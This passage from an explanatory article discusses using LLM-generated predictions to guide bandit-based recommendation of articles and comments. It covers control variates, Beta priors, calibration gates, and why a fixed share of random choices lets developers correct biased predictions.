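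The gains depend on how strongly the predictions correlate with real outcomes, and this correlation was modest on real data. One experiment used the rule to find the most accurate of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on exam questions. The prediction for all three was whether the free model Llama 3.1 70B answered the question correctly. The squared correlation (ρ²) averaged 0.15, and regret fell roughly in proportion. In a video recommendation task, ρ² was 0.07.

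The method gains this robustness by ignoring the LLM's prediction of B's average appeal, so it can't predict whether an unseen article is worth trying, and it begins by showing every option four times. It also needs predictions that vary between readers. LOLA's predictions depend only on the headline, so they are the same for every reader and can't correlate with individual clicks.

The bias cancels only if the two groups of readers come from the same population and the same fixed model makes both sets of predictions. Suppose the 10,000 predictions average 0.40 because they are for last year's readers, who were less interested in B's topic, while predictions for today's readers would average 0.45. With λ = 1, the estimate will then be 0.05 too low on average, however many clicks the site collects, and the interval will not account for this error. The same problem arises if the site shows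 B mainly to readers who seem likely to enjoy it, because they differ from the other readers. Ji and colleagues leave such personalised choices to future work.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Role of the prediction | Main assumption | How bias can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEUP | Estimate of the reward | Recorded errors resemble future ones, and the noise is known | The bonus persists where the model can't learn |
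| Gated pseudo-observations | Partial outcomes for unchosen options | Errors on chosen options represent the others | The gate does not register errors on neglected options |
| Smaller of two bounds | Limit on optimism | The LLM seldom underrates the best option by much | An underrated option gets no outcomes |
| Beta prior | Starting estimate | Real outcomes will outnumber the imaginary ones | Outcomes are too few or expire |
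| Control variate | Measure of how readers differ | Readers with and without outcomes come from one population | The populations differ |

The control variate assumes the least about the LLM and the most about who the readers are. It suits a small number of options that the site will show many times. With thousands of comments that each get 12 impressions a week, the site needs the LLM's opinion of each comment, so the size of the imaginary sample matters more.

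### Why some actions have to be random

All of these methods learn from outcomes that the explorer chose to collect. The problem is clearest in the calibration gate, which measures errors on chosen options but applies the resulting weight to predictions for unchosen ones. Suppose the LLM is right about statements but underrates questions by 0.2, so the learner shows questions in only 2% of rounds. The bias adds 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008 to the average squared error, which lowers the gated weight by less than 1%. In the other 98% of rounds, the learner still receives the LLM's wrong predictions for questions.

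Reweighting can correct for this if every option has a known chance of being shown. Developers divide each squared error by the learner's probability of choosing that option, so an error on an option with a 1% chance counts 100 times. Averaging these weighted errors over rounds and dividing by the number of options gives an estimate of the mean squared error with every option weighted equally.

The learner's own choices are rarely enough to correct the bias. A UCB rule gives every option except the current favourite zero probability of being chosen. Thompson sampling gives each option some chance, but with 400 pseudo-observations, article B's chance was about 1 in 40,000. A single outcome for B would then count about 40,000 times, which would make the average useless.

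Reserving some rounds for random choices solves this, and the number of clicks lost is predictable. If a site with five articles picks one at random in 5% of rounds, each article gets about 100 random showings in 10,000 rounds. About 50 showings are enough to detect a bias of 0.2 four times out of five. If a random pick loses 0.1 clicks on average, the site loses 50 clicks in total, compared with the 1,000 it lost by never trying B. Unlike a schedule that phases out random choices, a fixed share also catches errors that appear later, such as when readers' tastes change, but the site keeps losing clicks indefinitely.

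A separate group of users can serve a similar purpose. Lee and Kang evaluated their LLM scores using only clicks from the group with the uniform prior, because in the other two groups the scores had influenced which comments readers saw. In the uniform-prior group, the scores adjusted for gender rose with the actual click rate, while the second prior's scores had no clear relationship with it. Thompson sampling still chose the comments in that group, so popular ones were overrepresented.

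Random queries don't have to be chosen uniformly. Developers who suspect a problem with hedged answers can raise the share of random queries that go to those answers from 2% to 20%, which yields 50 outcomes for hedged answers from 250 queries instead of 2,500. Because they know the sampling probabilities, they can still estimate the average error over all responses by giving each hedged answer a tenth of its usual weight and every other answer slightly more than usual.
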